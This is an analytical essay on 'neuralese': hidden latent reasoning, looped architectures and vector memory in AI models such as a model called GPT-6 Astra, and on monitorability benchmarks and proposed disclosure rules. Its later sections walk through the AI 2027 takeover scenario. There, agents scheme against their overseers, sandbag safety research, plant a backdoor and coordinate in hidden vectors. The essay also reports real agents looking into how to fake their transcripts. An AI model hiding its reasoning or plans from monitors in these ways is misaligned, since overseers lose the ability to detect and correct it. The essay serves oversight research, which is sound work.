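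This is good evidence of latent reasoning, because Astra is very unlikely to have seen these questions before. Subramani acknowledges that some answers may have come from shortcuts. There were also few questions, and the person who wrote them chose the published examples because they were instructive, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

The results also show that a horizon in minutes is a poor measure of the number of hidden steps. Astra's estimated horizon is 30 minutes, but it gets questions wrong that a person who knew the facts could answer in less than two.

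Another test, LatentMathBench, removes the need to recall facts. It generates random lists of small calculations on a few variables, such as "b = b - d", and the model must give the final value of one variable as a single number, with no written reasoning. A model's score is the list length at which it answers correctly half the time. At first, Astra's score was about four times that of the next best OpenAI model, Sol, and seven times GPT-4's.

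Astra turned out to be guessing some final values without doing every step, which it could do because some operations make earlier results irrelevant. For example, dividing any whole number from 0 to 8 by 9 and dropping the remainder gives zero. New versions of the test used only swaps, or only addition, subtraction and a bitwise operation, none of which lose information in this way. All the models scored lower on these versions, but Astra still led by a factor of about three.

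The test was partly meant to look for the long hidden chains that a shared cache can create. Its results are weak evidence for such chains, because the prompt contains the whole calculation and models normally process the prompt in parallel.

Each of the three measurements has flaws, but contamination can't explain the results of the two that used new questions. So there was a jump in opaque reasoning, which answers Greenblatt's question. The cause is much harder to determine.

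### Why Astra is harder to monitor

OpenAI mainly attributes the drop in monitorability to Astra being more capable. Korbak, who had been looking for the cause inside the company, attributed it to "a jump in intelligence" rather than to changes in architecture or direct pressure on the chain of thought. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay published on 6 September, lists three causes. First, better initial training has made models much smarter without written reasoning. Second, models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, their reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages to people, other AIs and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to keep that supervision away from the reasoning. The third cause has more to do with training than with intelligence, and none of the three is about architecture.

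The system card makes a narrower claim than Korbak did. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't account for the rise in *controllability*, the ability to follow instructions about how to reason, but it doesn't give the same assurance about Astra's ability to solve problems without writing. The card reports that the two abilities are correlated. This could be because intelligence drives both. It could also be because looping improves the ability to solve problems without writing, which in turn makes controllability easier, since a model that can find the answer in its activations is freer to write whatever it likes.

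OpenAI's best evidence is that Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning. The architecture presumably stayed the same throughout, so it can't fully explain the rise. However, a looped model might respond to that training differently from an ordinary one.

The November study by Pachocki and colleagues linked some architectural changes to better reasoning without text. This makes it harder to dismiss architecture as a cause of Astra's jump, even if OpenAI is right about controllability.

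Critics think the drop is too large for general progress to explain. The time horizon had been doubling every year and then rose almost ninefold from one model to the next. Subramani argues that greater intelligence isn't really an explanation, because something specific must let the model take more steps before it writes. That seems right, though the mechanism doesn't have to be looping. A much larger model might represent facts in ways that make them easier to combine. OpenAI hasn't published Astra's size, so outsiders can't check whether its jump is unusual for a model its size.

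Subramani leans towards looping, because a model that repeats its layers gets more than one chance to look up a fact stored in an early layer. This is how looping helped the four-layer model get from Bizet to 1838. Looping also helped small models with nested arithmetic, even at equal depth, so it could explain the LatentMathBench results too.

Extra depth could also be enough, even with the limit that Pachocki gave. In the experiments on open-weight models, the time horizon doubled with every 1.3-fold increase in layers. At that rate, the jump from Sol to Astra would take

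$$1.3^{3.1}\approx 2.3$$

times the depth, and Astra could be up to four times as deep as Sol without contradicting Pachocki. The estimate is shaky, especially for loops, but it means that "within a factor of two of GPT-4" doesn't rule out depth as the main cause.

Training data could have contributed to these results. Contamination might account for part of the 30.9 minutes. The November study linked text generated by other models to higher controllability, so such text may be one reason Astra is better at shaping its reasoning. Some critics suggest that recent training text contains many descriptions of companies reading chains of thought, and that a model could learn from them to be careful about what it writes. That might explain a change in what Astra discloses, but not how it got through a five-step question without writing.

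These explanations are compatible, and the public evidence isn't enough to tell how much each contributed. Astra differs from Sol in many ways, and its loop count, depth and size are secret. OpenAI could learn more by training three smaller models on the same data: an ordinary one, a looped one, and an unlooped one as deep as the looped one. It could then test them on new multi-hop questions. If both deeper models beat the ordinary one by the same amount, depth would be the likely cause. If the looped model did best, repeating the layers would matter in itself. If all three scored about the same, the case for general capability or training data would be much stronger.

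## What commitments and disclosure rules should name

Some AI safety researchers want companies to promise not to build neuralese, or governments to forbid it. Because the word can refer to any of three ideas, a promise or law written for one may not cover the others.

### What a ban would forbid

If neuralese means latent reasoning, no company could keep a promise to avoid it, because every transformer does some reasoning in its activations. A company could at most promise a limit, such as a no-CoT time horizon of ten minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol would meet that limit and GPT-6 Astra would exceed it, whatever caused the jump between them. The limit would also restrict general progress, since models reason better without text as they get better at predicting text.

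A company could keep a promise to avoid architectural recurrence, but the promise would make an odd distinction between models of about the same depth. Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research give the example of replacing a 120-layer model with 60 layers run twice, which leaves the depth about the same. A ban on recurrence would allow the first model but forbid the second.

It would even allow models much deeper than the ones it forbids. By their approximation, each layer adds 89 steps of opaque serial depth in a model with vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of about a million tokens. A 20-layer model looped twice has a depth of 3,560, while an ordinary 120-layer model has 10,680. Small looped models have reasoned better without text than ordinary models of equal depth, which is some reason to test looped models separately, but it doesn't make the deeper ordinary model safe.

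A limit on depth avoids this problem if it covers enough of the computation. Suppose a company promises that its models will never take more than 15,000 steps for each token they write. The 120-layer model complies, taking 10,680. The company then adds a memory that saves the model's top vector at the end of each episode and feeds it into the first layer in the next. The number of steps per token doesn't change, but after 1,000 episodes the unreadable chain behind the stored vector is over ten million steps long. Sheffield and colleagues avoid this gap by measuring a whole "AI system", which includes an agent's memories and any other agents with which it exchanges vectors.

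Even that measure misses keys and values that return to the layers they came from, because they add almost no depth, as in the nut allergy example. A rule has to mention stored vectors to cover them. Banning all stored vectors would go too far, because it would include ordinary prompt caches, which an overseer can recompute from the text. The rule could instead forbid stored vectors that nobody can recompute from the text in the model's current context.

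The table applies each rule to systems built on these examples.

| System | Ban on recurrence | Limit of 15,000 steps per token | Ban on stored vectors that text can't rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 layers run twice | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| 120 different layers | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| 120 layers, with 100 vectors fed back before the answer | forbidden | forbidden | allowed |
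| 120 layers, with a top vector saved for the next episode | forbidden if the ban covers paths between episodes | allowed | forbidden |
| 120 layers, with saved keys and values of a deleted text | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| 120 layers, reasoning in an invented vocabulary | allowed | allowed | allowed |

### What outsiders want developers to report

In 2025, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to create tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. For example, a developer might consider whether to go ahead with a new architecture that has no monitorable chain of thought, then document the decision in the system card if it deploys the model. A developer could also go back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability falls during training.

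These recommendations address latent reasoning through its effect on monitors and include architectural recurrence as an example. They don't mention memory between episodes. They also aren't binding, because the researchers, many of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, signed as individuals. OpenAI did publish monitorability results for Astra. It's debatable whether it also owed an explanation of the architecture, since Astra still has a chain of thought that monitors can use, though it is less informative.

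Part of this request is already in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. As Constantin points out, the code has developers report on monitorability to the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. For each of their most advanced models, signatories describe new architectures that materially improve capability or efficiency, and report information that bears on whether safety measures still work. The code's example is a chain of thought that has become harder for people to read.

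Looping and vector feedback fit the first provision if they bring a large enough improvement. Latent reasoning fits the second less clearly, because a chain of thought can leave out more of the reasoning and stay just as legible. The example shouldn't limit the second provision, though, and a company that read the provision broadly would also report omissions. Neither provision mentions stored vectors, so a company could argue that a new memory is an addition to its software rather than a new architecture.

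The most detailed proposal, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), came a week after Astra's release. It would have companies publish the rough range of opaque serial depth across their most capable models, with outside verification. These models would include internal prototypes at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Companies would also disclose whether their agents communicate in vectors, store shared memories as vectors or receive parts of each other's KV caches. The last disclosure is needed because sharing a cache can let agents exchange a lot of hidden information while adding little depth.

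Redwood Research suggests a second measurement that doesn't depend on architecture. A company would compare how much a new method improves its models with and without written reasoning. If past models had gained one point without written reasoning for every two points overall, and a new design gained three points for every two, the design would deserve a closer look. Ordinary progress would eventually trigger a warning based on a fixed ten-minute limit, but it would not trigger this one.

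The proposal also includes stress tests. A model gets an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, and testers see whether it can complete the second without a monitor noticing. They start by telling the model to avoid detection, then improve the prompt, then train the model to hide what it is doing. Outside experts would see the unredacted results and run their own experiments, perhaps every six months. Each company would also publish a policy explaining which designs it considers risky, what evidence would show they are acceptable, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Redwood Research would also like to know roughly how much computing power and how many researchers a company devotes to such designs, since that could reveal a change of direction before the company releases a product.

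*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that companies give outsiders access to chains of thought and report four indicators: how natural the text is, how faithful it is, how much misbehaviour monitors detect, and how much the chain of thought helps them do so. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them disclosed all four. These indicators could reveal harm from any of the three ideas, but not which one caused it.

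### What the companies have said

The closest thing to a shared position comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. Its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advises developers to prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning, "all else equal", until interpretability methods offer similar insight. This advice is about recurrence and would count against vector feedback, but a company could follow it and still choose vector feedback for a large enough gain in performance.

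OpenAI's main statement is Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4's depth. That covers recurrence, but only in the models that existed in September 2026, so it isn't a promise about later ones. Google DeepMind's researchers defined opaque serial depth, but this measure doesn't commit the company to any particular depth.

Microsoft has stated the broadest principle: "if humans can't understand it, humans can't oversee it". Baronchelli quotes the line from Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft meant to guide its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Microsoft repeated the line in December in a report on AI policy, which argues that companies should be able to monitor advanced agents before giving them more autonomy in AI research. The principle would cover all three ideas, and invented vocabularies as well. But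 every current model does some computation that people can't understand, so the principle needs a threshold before anyone could say whether a model meets it.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, giving his personal view, proposes a more testable commitment in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*. Companies would use a model internally only if it could not complete sophisticated sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it, even after testers had tried hard to bring out its abilities. The monitor could use any interpretability tools the company uses in practice. Hubinger suggests starting with a joint statement or a transparency requirement.

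### Judging the design or the result

Hubinger's proposal would let a company build any kind of model, including a looped one or one that reasons entirely in vectors, provided the company's monitors could still catch sabotage. If a model failed this test, the company could improve its monitors or undo the change that made the model harder to monitor. The proposal also covers an ordinary model that has become dangerously good at latent reasoning, which a ban on recurrence would miss.

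A reply to the post argues for a rule about architecture instead, or for both. By the time a company can run the sabotage test, it has spent a lot on the model and wants to use it. Its staff would then argue over how hard the testers should have tried and whether a last-minute improvement to the monitor was good enough. The tests also cover only the kinds of sabotage someone thought to include, while a readable chain of thought can reveal problems nobody was looking for.

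Hubinger answers that it is easier to get a design withdrawn once there is evidence that it does harm. The best counterargument is that the evidence might come too late. Suppose an ordinary design and a new one both start with a no-CoT time horizon of three minutes, which doubles every year with the ordinary design and every six months with the new one. A test of the first models finds no difference. Two years later the horizons are 12 and 48 minutes, and the company may have built its training methods and hardware around the new design.

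This is a good reason for an early rule about depth, which anyone with the plans can calculate before training starts. The sabotage test is still needed, because depth is a poor guide to what a model has learned to do. To cover persistent vector memory, testers would also have to test copies of the model that have memories from real work.

### Evidence that a company has kept its word

The table shows which ideas each proposal or statement covers and what would show compliance.

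| Proposal or statement | Latent reasoning | Architectural recurrence | Persistent vector memory | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | yes, through its effect on monitors | as an example | no | test results and explanations in system cards |
| EU code of practice | if it weakens safety measures | if it brings a material improvement | not by name | a report to the AI Office |
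| Redwood Research | yes | yes | yes | verified depth figures, tests without written reasoning, answers about stored vectors |
| Frontier Model Forum | no | yes | no | depth figures for the designs a company considered |
| Pachocki's statement | no | yes | no | the counting method and an outside check |
| Microsoft's principle | in principle | in principle | in principle | a threshold and a test, still to be defined |
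| Hubinger's proposal | yes, through sabotage tests | through its effects | if testers include used memories | sabotage attempts that monitors caught |

Persistent vector memory gets the least attention, although it may be the easiest to document. A company could list every place where its systems keep vectors after an episode ends, which programs write and read them, how long they last, and whether it still has the text they came from. An auditor could check this list against the servers and test the listed vectors by swapping or erasing them.

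A useful promise would therefore have three separate parts. A company could promise to limit the longest unreadable chain across its whole system to, say, twice that of a named open-weight model, counted by a published method. It could also promise to publish its models' results on new problems that they must answer without writing out their reasoning, and to store no vectors beyond those in its inventory. An employee could identify and report a breach of any of these, whereas it would be unclear what counted as breaking a promise to avoid neuralese.

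### Trade secrets and loopholes

Companies will object that their architectures are trade secrets. Redwood Research accepts that its proposal would reveal some intellectual property but considers the public interest more important. It also suggests ways to reveal less. The outside verifier could interview employees and give them a channel for reporting false figures, without seeing the architecture. A company could also state depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's. A competitor who learns that a model is 1.5 times as deep as DeepSeek-V4 can't tell whether it has more layers or repeats some of them. Disclosure might still spread the technique, because competitors who saw a large rise in depth alongside a much better model would have reason to try the same.

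A harder problem is that companies could satisfy a measure without preserving what it is meant to protect. Sheffield and colleagues describe a system built to do this. After each pass, a natural language autoencoder turns the model's final activations into a long block of English, and a second network converts it back into activations for the next pass. Every path goes through words, so the system seems shallow. But if the reconstruction is nearly perfect, the model is in effect feeding back vectors, and the English may mean nothing to a reader. Their definition excludes such text, but applying it requires someone to judge how the developer trained the system.

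A stricter formula can have loopholes too. Sheffield and colleagues point out a way around the simpler rule that counts any output of a few bits as readable. One pass that uses a lot of compute could store thousands of bits in the cache, and thousands of passes that use very little compute could each release a few of them. The rule would count each output as readable, but together they would carry as much information as a vector.

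Unlike depth figures, tests without written reasoning measure what a model can do, so a clever description of its architecture doesn't improve the result. But a model might not use its full ability, and testers who train it on similar problems to bring that ability out may teach it something new. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that training may simply teach models to do well on alignment benchmarks. Using depth figures and tests together makes gaming harder, since a trick that hides depth wouldn't lower the test scores. Because the measures are unsettled, publishing the evidence seems more useful for now than certifying that a model has passed.

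### The cost of readable reasoning

If reasoning in vectors made models much better, companies that avoided it would fall behind. An agreement to avoid it might hold for a few years and then collapse, after which companies would rush to apply enormous computing power to designs that nobody had studied at scale. This is the strongest argument against a long-lasting ban, and also a reason to let researchers study such designs in small models while the agreement holds.

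For now, such limits seem to sacrifice little, since published results give little reason to use many loops or to replace long written reasoning with vectors. A company that limited depth to twice that of current models would lose little that anyone has publicly demonstrated. That may change, so a limit would need a review date or a condition for lifting it, like the Frontier Model Forum's condition about interpretability. *Suspicious Minds* (Cullen O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) is stricter, arguing that gains in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinize AI.

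Korbak and colleagues also warn that a firm promise to preserve monitorability could rule out some kinds of training on a model's reasoning that might make the model much safer but its text somewhat less informative. This is a good argument against freezing how companies train the chain of thought, but not against limits on depth or stored vectors, which leave developers free to train the chain of thought in any ordinary way.

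### Whether the text is worth protecting

Some critics doubt that reading a model's reasoning was ever a reliable safeguard. The unmentioned influences in the diagnosis experiments and Astra's control over its written reasoning support that doubt. Someone replying to Hubinger asks how companies can still rely on monitoring after it failed in several serious incidents. According to Baronchelli, Microsoft reported that agents in the Hugging Face attack looked into how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts.

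These are good reasons not to depend on the text alone. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) recommends limiting each agent's permissions, enforcing the limits with software outside the model, and keeping records that others can verify independently. These controls work the same way whether a model reasons in words or vectors, and they would be needed even if every company promised to keep reasoning readable.

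But records of actions often show what an agent did without showing why. If an agent deletes a test file, the record looks the same whether the agent was clearing up or hiding a flaw. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack found the agents' chains of thought useful, despite the agents' interest in tampering with their transcripts. Chains of thought can be worth keeping even though they are imperfect evidence, especially for long plans, and the tools for reading vectors aren't yet good enough to replace them.

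## Which steps of a takeover scenario need which capability

Readable reasoning is most useful for catching long secret plans, and forecasts of AI takeover usually include one. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, has goals that the company didn't intend. OpenBrain uses 300,000 copies of it to help build the next model, Agent-5, and the copies secretly plan to make Agent-5 serve them rather than the company. Researchers notice warning signs, and a committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. The AIs take over in the "race" ending, where the committee carries on, while people stay in control in the "slowdown" ending, where it stops to reassess.

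### Five premises about hidden thinking

The secrecy of this plan rests on five premises, which the table ties to events in the scenario.

| Premise | In the scenario | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| A model reasons about its overseers without leaving a trace | Agent-4 may hide illicit research in vectors that people can't interpret | latent reasoning |
| It can reason this way for long enough to form a plan | Agent-4 works out how to control Agent-5 and which safety research to do badly | architectural recurrence, especially vector feedback |
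| The plan survives the end of an episode | the agents' long-term memory is a bundle of vectors | persistent vector memory |
| Copies share the plan | many agents use the same memory bank | a shared vector memory, or vectors sent between running copies |
| Overseers can't reconstruct the plan | Agent-3, which monitors Agent-4, can't understand its vectors | any of the three, if tools for reading vectors are poor |

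These premises give a model the opportunity to plot, but not a motive. In the slowdown ending of the AI Futures Project's scenario, OpenBrain builds Safer-1, a model that reasons in English. Its training still gives it bad goals, but people can read its reasoning, so it can't plot much without someone noticing.

### Other ways to keep a plan secret

Most of the argument would fail without latent reasoning, which is the hardest of the three capabilities to remove because every transformer has some of it. A model with almost none would have to write down even a short thought about its overseers, perhaps disguised as something innocent. Recurrence wouldn't help much, since a loop can only extend reasoning that the layers can do.

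A long plan may need less hidden reasoning than the scenario's emphasis on neuralese suggests. In a note to the race ending, the AI Futures Project points out that research on making Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 closely resembles research on making it follow OpenBrain's rules, so Agent-4 does most of the work openly. It hides the rest by disguising it and perhaps by hacking its servers, and the note mentions uninterpretable vectors only as a further possibility. Removing recurrence would make the scenario's argument much weaker but wouldn't defeat it, because Agent-4 could still do the technical work openly. It would have trouble with the strategy, such as deciding which lies to tell and keeping them consistent, because it would have to work that out in short hidden steps or in disguised text.

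Even without vector memory, Agent-4 could carry its plan beyond a single episode by writing innocent-looking notes. Its weights would also preserve its goals, so each copy could come up with a similar plan again. Later training could preserve some of what the models learn too, because in the scenario OpenBrain has been updating their weights daily since January 2027, two months before it adopts neuralese.

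The slowdown ending illustrates how well versions of a model might coordinate through similar weights alone. OpenBrain isolates frozen versions of Agent-4 from different weeks and asks them the same questions. Although they can't communicate, they all claim that their research is too complicated for people to understand. When the researchers ask about details, the versions contradict each other. Similar weights were enough for them to adopt the same simple strategy, but they needed shared memory to keep a detailed cover story consistent. This is fiction, so it isn't evidence of how real models would behave, but the distinction is plausible.

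A vector memory would help copies of an AI coordinate only if they shared it, and copies that exchanged vectors while running could coordinate without any lasting memory. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, calls communication between AIs pivotal because researchers can't check what AIs are discussing if the messages are vectors. Without vector messages, the copies would have to use coded text or rely on having the same goals. Some of Agent-5's copies face a similar restriction because they run on isolated servers, but they use hidden loopholes to pass secrets to the rest.

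The premise that overseers can't reconstruct the plan is only partly true even within the story. OpenBrain's researchers find that adding noise to Agent-4 makes it *better* at some safety research, as if it had been trying to do badly. Probes also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover during unrelated work. But probes give false alarms, and the company's leaders consider the evidence inconclusive. The committee has the same evidence in both endings and votes 6–4 each time, once to continue and once to slow down. Readable reasoning would probably have made the evidence clearer, but the outcome also depends on how people act on uncertain evidence.

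People could still miss the plan even if the text were readable. The AI Futures Project estimates that if OpenBrain spent 1% of its computing power on monitoring, with a monitor that used a tenth as much computing power as Agent-4, it could check only a tenth of Agent-4's forward passes. In the race ending, people can still read all the code Agent-5 writes, but they can't understand it.

### Recurrence without vector memory

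Suppose OpenBrain gives Agent-4 vector feedback but lets it keep only text notes. The system deletes every vector at the end of each episode.

A copy could still plan at length during one episode and act on the plan before the episode ended. For example, it might weaken a safety test without writing down why. The next copy wouldn't know unless it found the change or read a note about it. It could decide from scratch to do something similar, but it might choose a different test or give a different excuse.

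Suppose investigators then ask ten copies why an experiment failed. If each copy independently has a 99% chance of choosing the most obvious excuse, the chance that all ten choose it is

$$0.99^{10}\approx 90\%$$

If the question is more specific and each copy has only a 60% chance of choosing the same excuse, the chance that all ten match falls to $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. The copies could give the same general excuse but would probably contradict each other under detailed questioning.

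The nearest case in the scenario is when the committee locks the shared memory bank. Agent-4 keeps its recurrence, but its half a million copies now have to message each other in English on Slack, a workplace chat service. Weaker models read every message to look for lies. Agent-4 mostly sticks to its assigned work, and contradictions help OpenBrain gather enough evidence to shut it down.

Locking the memory late is less safe than never having had it. Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity, so it could have hidden a backdoor in the network while its copies could still coordinate. A copy that knew nothing of the original plan might later find the backdoor and use it.

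The premise about long hidden plans would also be in doubt if the model had only two or three loops and an ordinary cache instead of vector feedback. The model would then have to carry a long plan in its written reasoning or in many disguised fragments.

### Vector memory without recurrence

Suppose that Agent-4 is an ordinary transformer that reasons in text, and that its copies share a vector memory. If the system loads each stored vector back into the layer it came from, the copies can share observations but can't build a long hidden chain of reasoning. One copy might store that a certain reviewer is on holiday, and another that a security check runs only on Fridays. A third could combine the two in a single pass and choose when to make a suspicious change. A longer strategy would still have to appear in text somewhere, where monitors might catch it.

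The limit disappears if the memory returns top-layer vectors to the first layer. The length of the hidden chain then depends on how the system schedules updates. If 300,000 copies each update the memory once a day, one after another, they make about 3.5 updates a second, and after 60 days the chain could be 18 million passes long. If every copy instead reads the same version each morning and the system merges all their changes at night, the chain grows by only one pass a day and is 60 passes long after 60 days.

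The same design could therefore stay shallow or become very deep, depending on a choice that might look like routine server management. Nobody has shown that a model can learn to use such a chain. But a company that wanted shared memory without deep hidden reasoning could merge updates in batches, and an auditor could check whether it had done so.

In a conspiracy like Agent-4's, many copies have to keep a detailed story consistent, which is harder without vector memory, and a single copy has to work out a complicated strategy unseen, which is harder without recurrence. If the AI had only one of these capabilities, the conspiracy's success would depend much more on disguised text, luck or careless overseers.

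### The case for treating them together

A company might adopt both recurrence and vector memory because it wants agents to work for weeks without wasting time on notes. Once it has trained a model to read its own vectors, saving some of them to disk may seem like a small step, since it would already have given up much of the readability it might have hesitated to lose. The scenario introduces both in a single breakthrough, and in a later AI Futures Project story, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, OpenBrain again adopts "neuralese recurrence and memory" together.

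Different techniques can also do the same damage, so a takeover forecast could be right in its main point even if the AIs hid their plans in an artificial language or coded English instead of vectors.

The most interesting argument for grouping them concerns continual learning, in which a model's weights keep changing while people use it. A commenter on Rauno Arike's *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* (2025) calls continual learning analogous to neuralese because it carries information forward in a form that nobody can read. The commenter also expects AI systems to need continual learning whether or not vector feedback proves useful.

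Training can make up for missing recurrence as well as missing memory. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain trains Agent-3 to reach conclusions in one step that previously took it a lot of thinking. The model can then build on those conclusions, and further training can compress the new results too. Each round works like one step of a very slow recurrent loop, in which the weights store the results for the next round.

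Arike replies that a model without enough depth would still have to write out any long reasoning about defeating safety measures, however it learned the relevant facts. This is true the first time a model reasons something out, but once training has built the conclusion into the weights, the model can use it without writing it out again. It might also reach the conclusion through a series of short hidden steps, with training between them, and never write it out. A monitor would then need to compare versions of the model as well as read transcripts.

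Latent reasoning improves as models get better anyway, but vector feedback slows training, and vector memory is hard to train over many episodes. The three capabilities are therefore likely to arrive at different times, with different warning signs: higher scores without written reasoning for latent reasoning, greater hidden depth for vector feedback, and new stores of vectors for vector memory.

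The remedies also differ in the slowdown ending. OpenBrain can lock the memory bank while Agent-4 is still running, but it removes recurrence by going back to an older base model and training Safer-1. Agent-4 could speed up AI research 70-fold, while Safer-1 at first manages only 20-fold. Safer-1 also lacks vector memory, so we can't tell from the story how much of this loss comes from removing recurrence. But a company in OpenBrain's position would want to know that it could switch off vector memory in a day.

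Companies can have commercial reasons to avoid these changes. In the later AI Futures Project story, a fictional company called Elaris Labs experiments with neuralese but keeps readable reasoning, because vectors make it harder to catch models that cheat on their tasks. Grouping latent reasoning, architectural recurrence and persistent vector memory together is useful for asking whether overseers will lose the ability to see what models are thinking, but less useful for predicting which change will come first or deciding what to do about it.

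### What the forecasts would test

The word "neuralese" refers to different events in different public forecasts. In November 2025, 49 forecasters on the forecasting website Metaculus gave a median date of 1 December 2027 for the question *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025). Three months earlier, 13 forecasters had given a median of 19 June 2027, with about a 10% chance that the release would come in 2030 or later.

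A public release would settle this question. A secret model like Agent-3 wouldn't count, and neither would vector memory without recurrence. Even if *AI 2027* had every date right, the answer would be July 2027 at the earliest, when OpenBrain releases a smaller version of Agent-3, rather than March, when Agent-3 itself appears.

The question's title doesn't specify which kind of recurrence counts. If looping were enough, Huginn would qualify, but it was already public when the question opened in June 2025, so the forecasters evidently expected something more, probably vector feedback. The reports of looping in GPT-6 Astra therefore don't clearly settle the question.

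Manifold's play-money market *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"* is about whether a leading model with millions of users will think in neuralese by the end of 2030. The market's creator would probably resolve it as "yes" whenever people can't follow the model's thinking, even if the model began with readable English that further training made unintelligible. The test is therefore readability, so a model could meet it with none of the three capabilities, while one that looped its layers but still wrote understandable reasoning probably wouldn't. The market's probability was 86% in November 2025 and 70% in February 2026, with only about 20 traders.

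Fabien Roger's question, *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts*, comes closest to a test of hidden depth. Its full title mentions "intermediate thoughts and memories", but its criteria apply only to how a model generates an answer, so an AI with years of stored vectors could still count as mainly using text. The question is also triggered only when someone announces an AI that lets companies make 300 days of progress in ten days, which is far more demanding than a new architecture.

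Manifold's *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text?* was at 47% in December 2025, with about ten traders. A "no" wouldn't necessarily mean that the AI reasoned in vectors for a long time, because Roger also requires at least a million serial operations per answer for a "yes". At 400 serial operations per forward pass, that takes 2,500 tokens. A model with no recurrence would fail this condition if it was good enough at latent reasoning to need only 1,000 tokens.

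Arike adopts Roger's measure but lowers the limit on hidden operations from 100,000 to 10,000. Qwen3-235B, a deep open-weight model from 2025, does about 470 per pass by Arike's count. To exceed the limit, it would have to run through its layers about 21 times without writing anything, so two loops would be far too few. Arike collects six arguments for a transition to neuralese and seven against, but doesn't predict a date or give a probability. The table sorts the arguments by topic.

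| Subject | For a transition | Against a transition |
|---|---|---|
| Vector feedback | text loses information; post-training, where feedback costs less, is growing | language is a strong starting point for reasoning; feedback prevents parallel training |
| Any deep recurrence | research is active; it can do more in principle | nobody had made it work at scale; deeper passes slow training |
| Thinking without words | some people seem to do it; training may find it easier | people still rely heavily on words |
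| Readable reasoning | none | it has business value; it has safety value |
| Memory between episodes | none | none |

Some of the arguments about vector feedback don't apply to looped models. A looped transformer can train on every position of a text at once, so the objection that recurrence prevents parallel training hardly applies to it. The extra depth still makes each training step slower, which matters because companies rarely let a training run last more than six months. The claim that nobody had made recurrence work at scale looks weaker for loops since larger looped models appeared in 2026, but it still holds for vector feedback in public research.

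Arike's argument about post-training also partly tests *AI 2027*'s prediction that vector feedback would become worthwhile once post-training made up a larger share of total training. Initial training used to take about 100 times as much computing power as post-training, but xAI's announcement of Grok 4 in 2025 suggested that the two were now about equal. The condition may therefore already have been met in at least one model, without any public sign of vector feedback. A commenter suggests that companies might stay with text partly because a model can reread its written reasoning, find the mistake, insert a correction and train on the improved version. Arike agrees that this is a reason, though a model might eventually learn to examine its vectors in a similar way.

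Forecasters pay little attention to memory. One Manifold market, which closes on 1 January 2027, concerns "quasilinguistic neural representations", vectors arranged in a graph to store knowledge. An open-source AI forecasting system counts only if it performs much worse when ordinary text or plain vectors replace the graph. This market is closer to persistent vector memory than the other questions are, but a memory without a graph, such as RPMem, wouldn't qualify.

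In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt expects language models to still use "text-based chain-of-thought, not neuralese" at the end of that year. A leading model that reasoned mainly in fed-back vectors would prove this prediction wrong. A looped model that also wrote out its reasoning would be a borderline case, and stored vectors alone wouldn't affect the prediction. Lunt proposes a "persistent state across runs", but uses "run" to mean producing a single token, so this is a form of recurrence, not memory between episodes.

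All the market prices above predate the September 2026 reports about Astra, so they don't reflect how forecasters responded to those reports. It would be more useful to forecast separately whether a leading company will release a model that feeds back at least 20 vectors between written tokens, whether a widely used agent will store vectors that nobody can rebuild from its text, and when a model will reach a given score on new problems without writing anything down.
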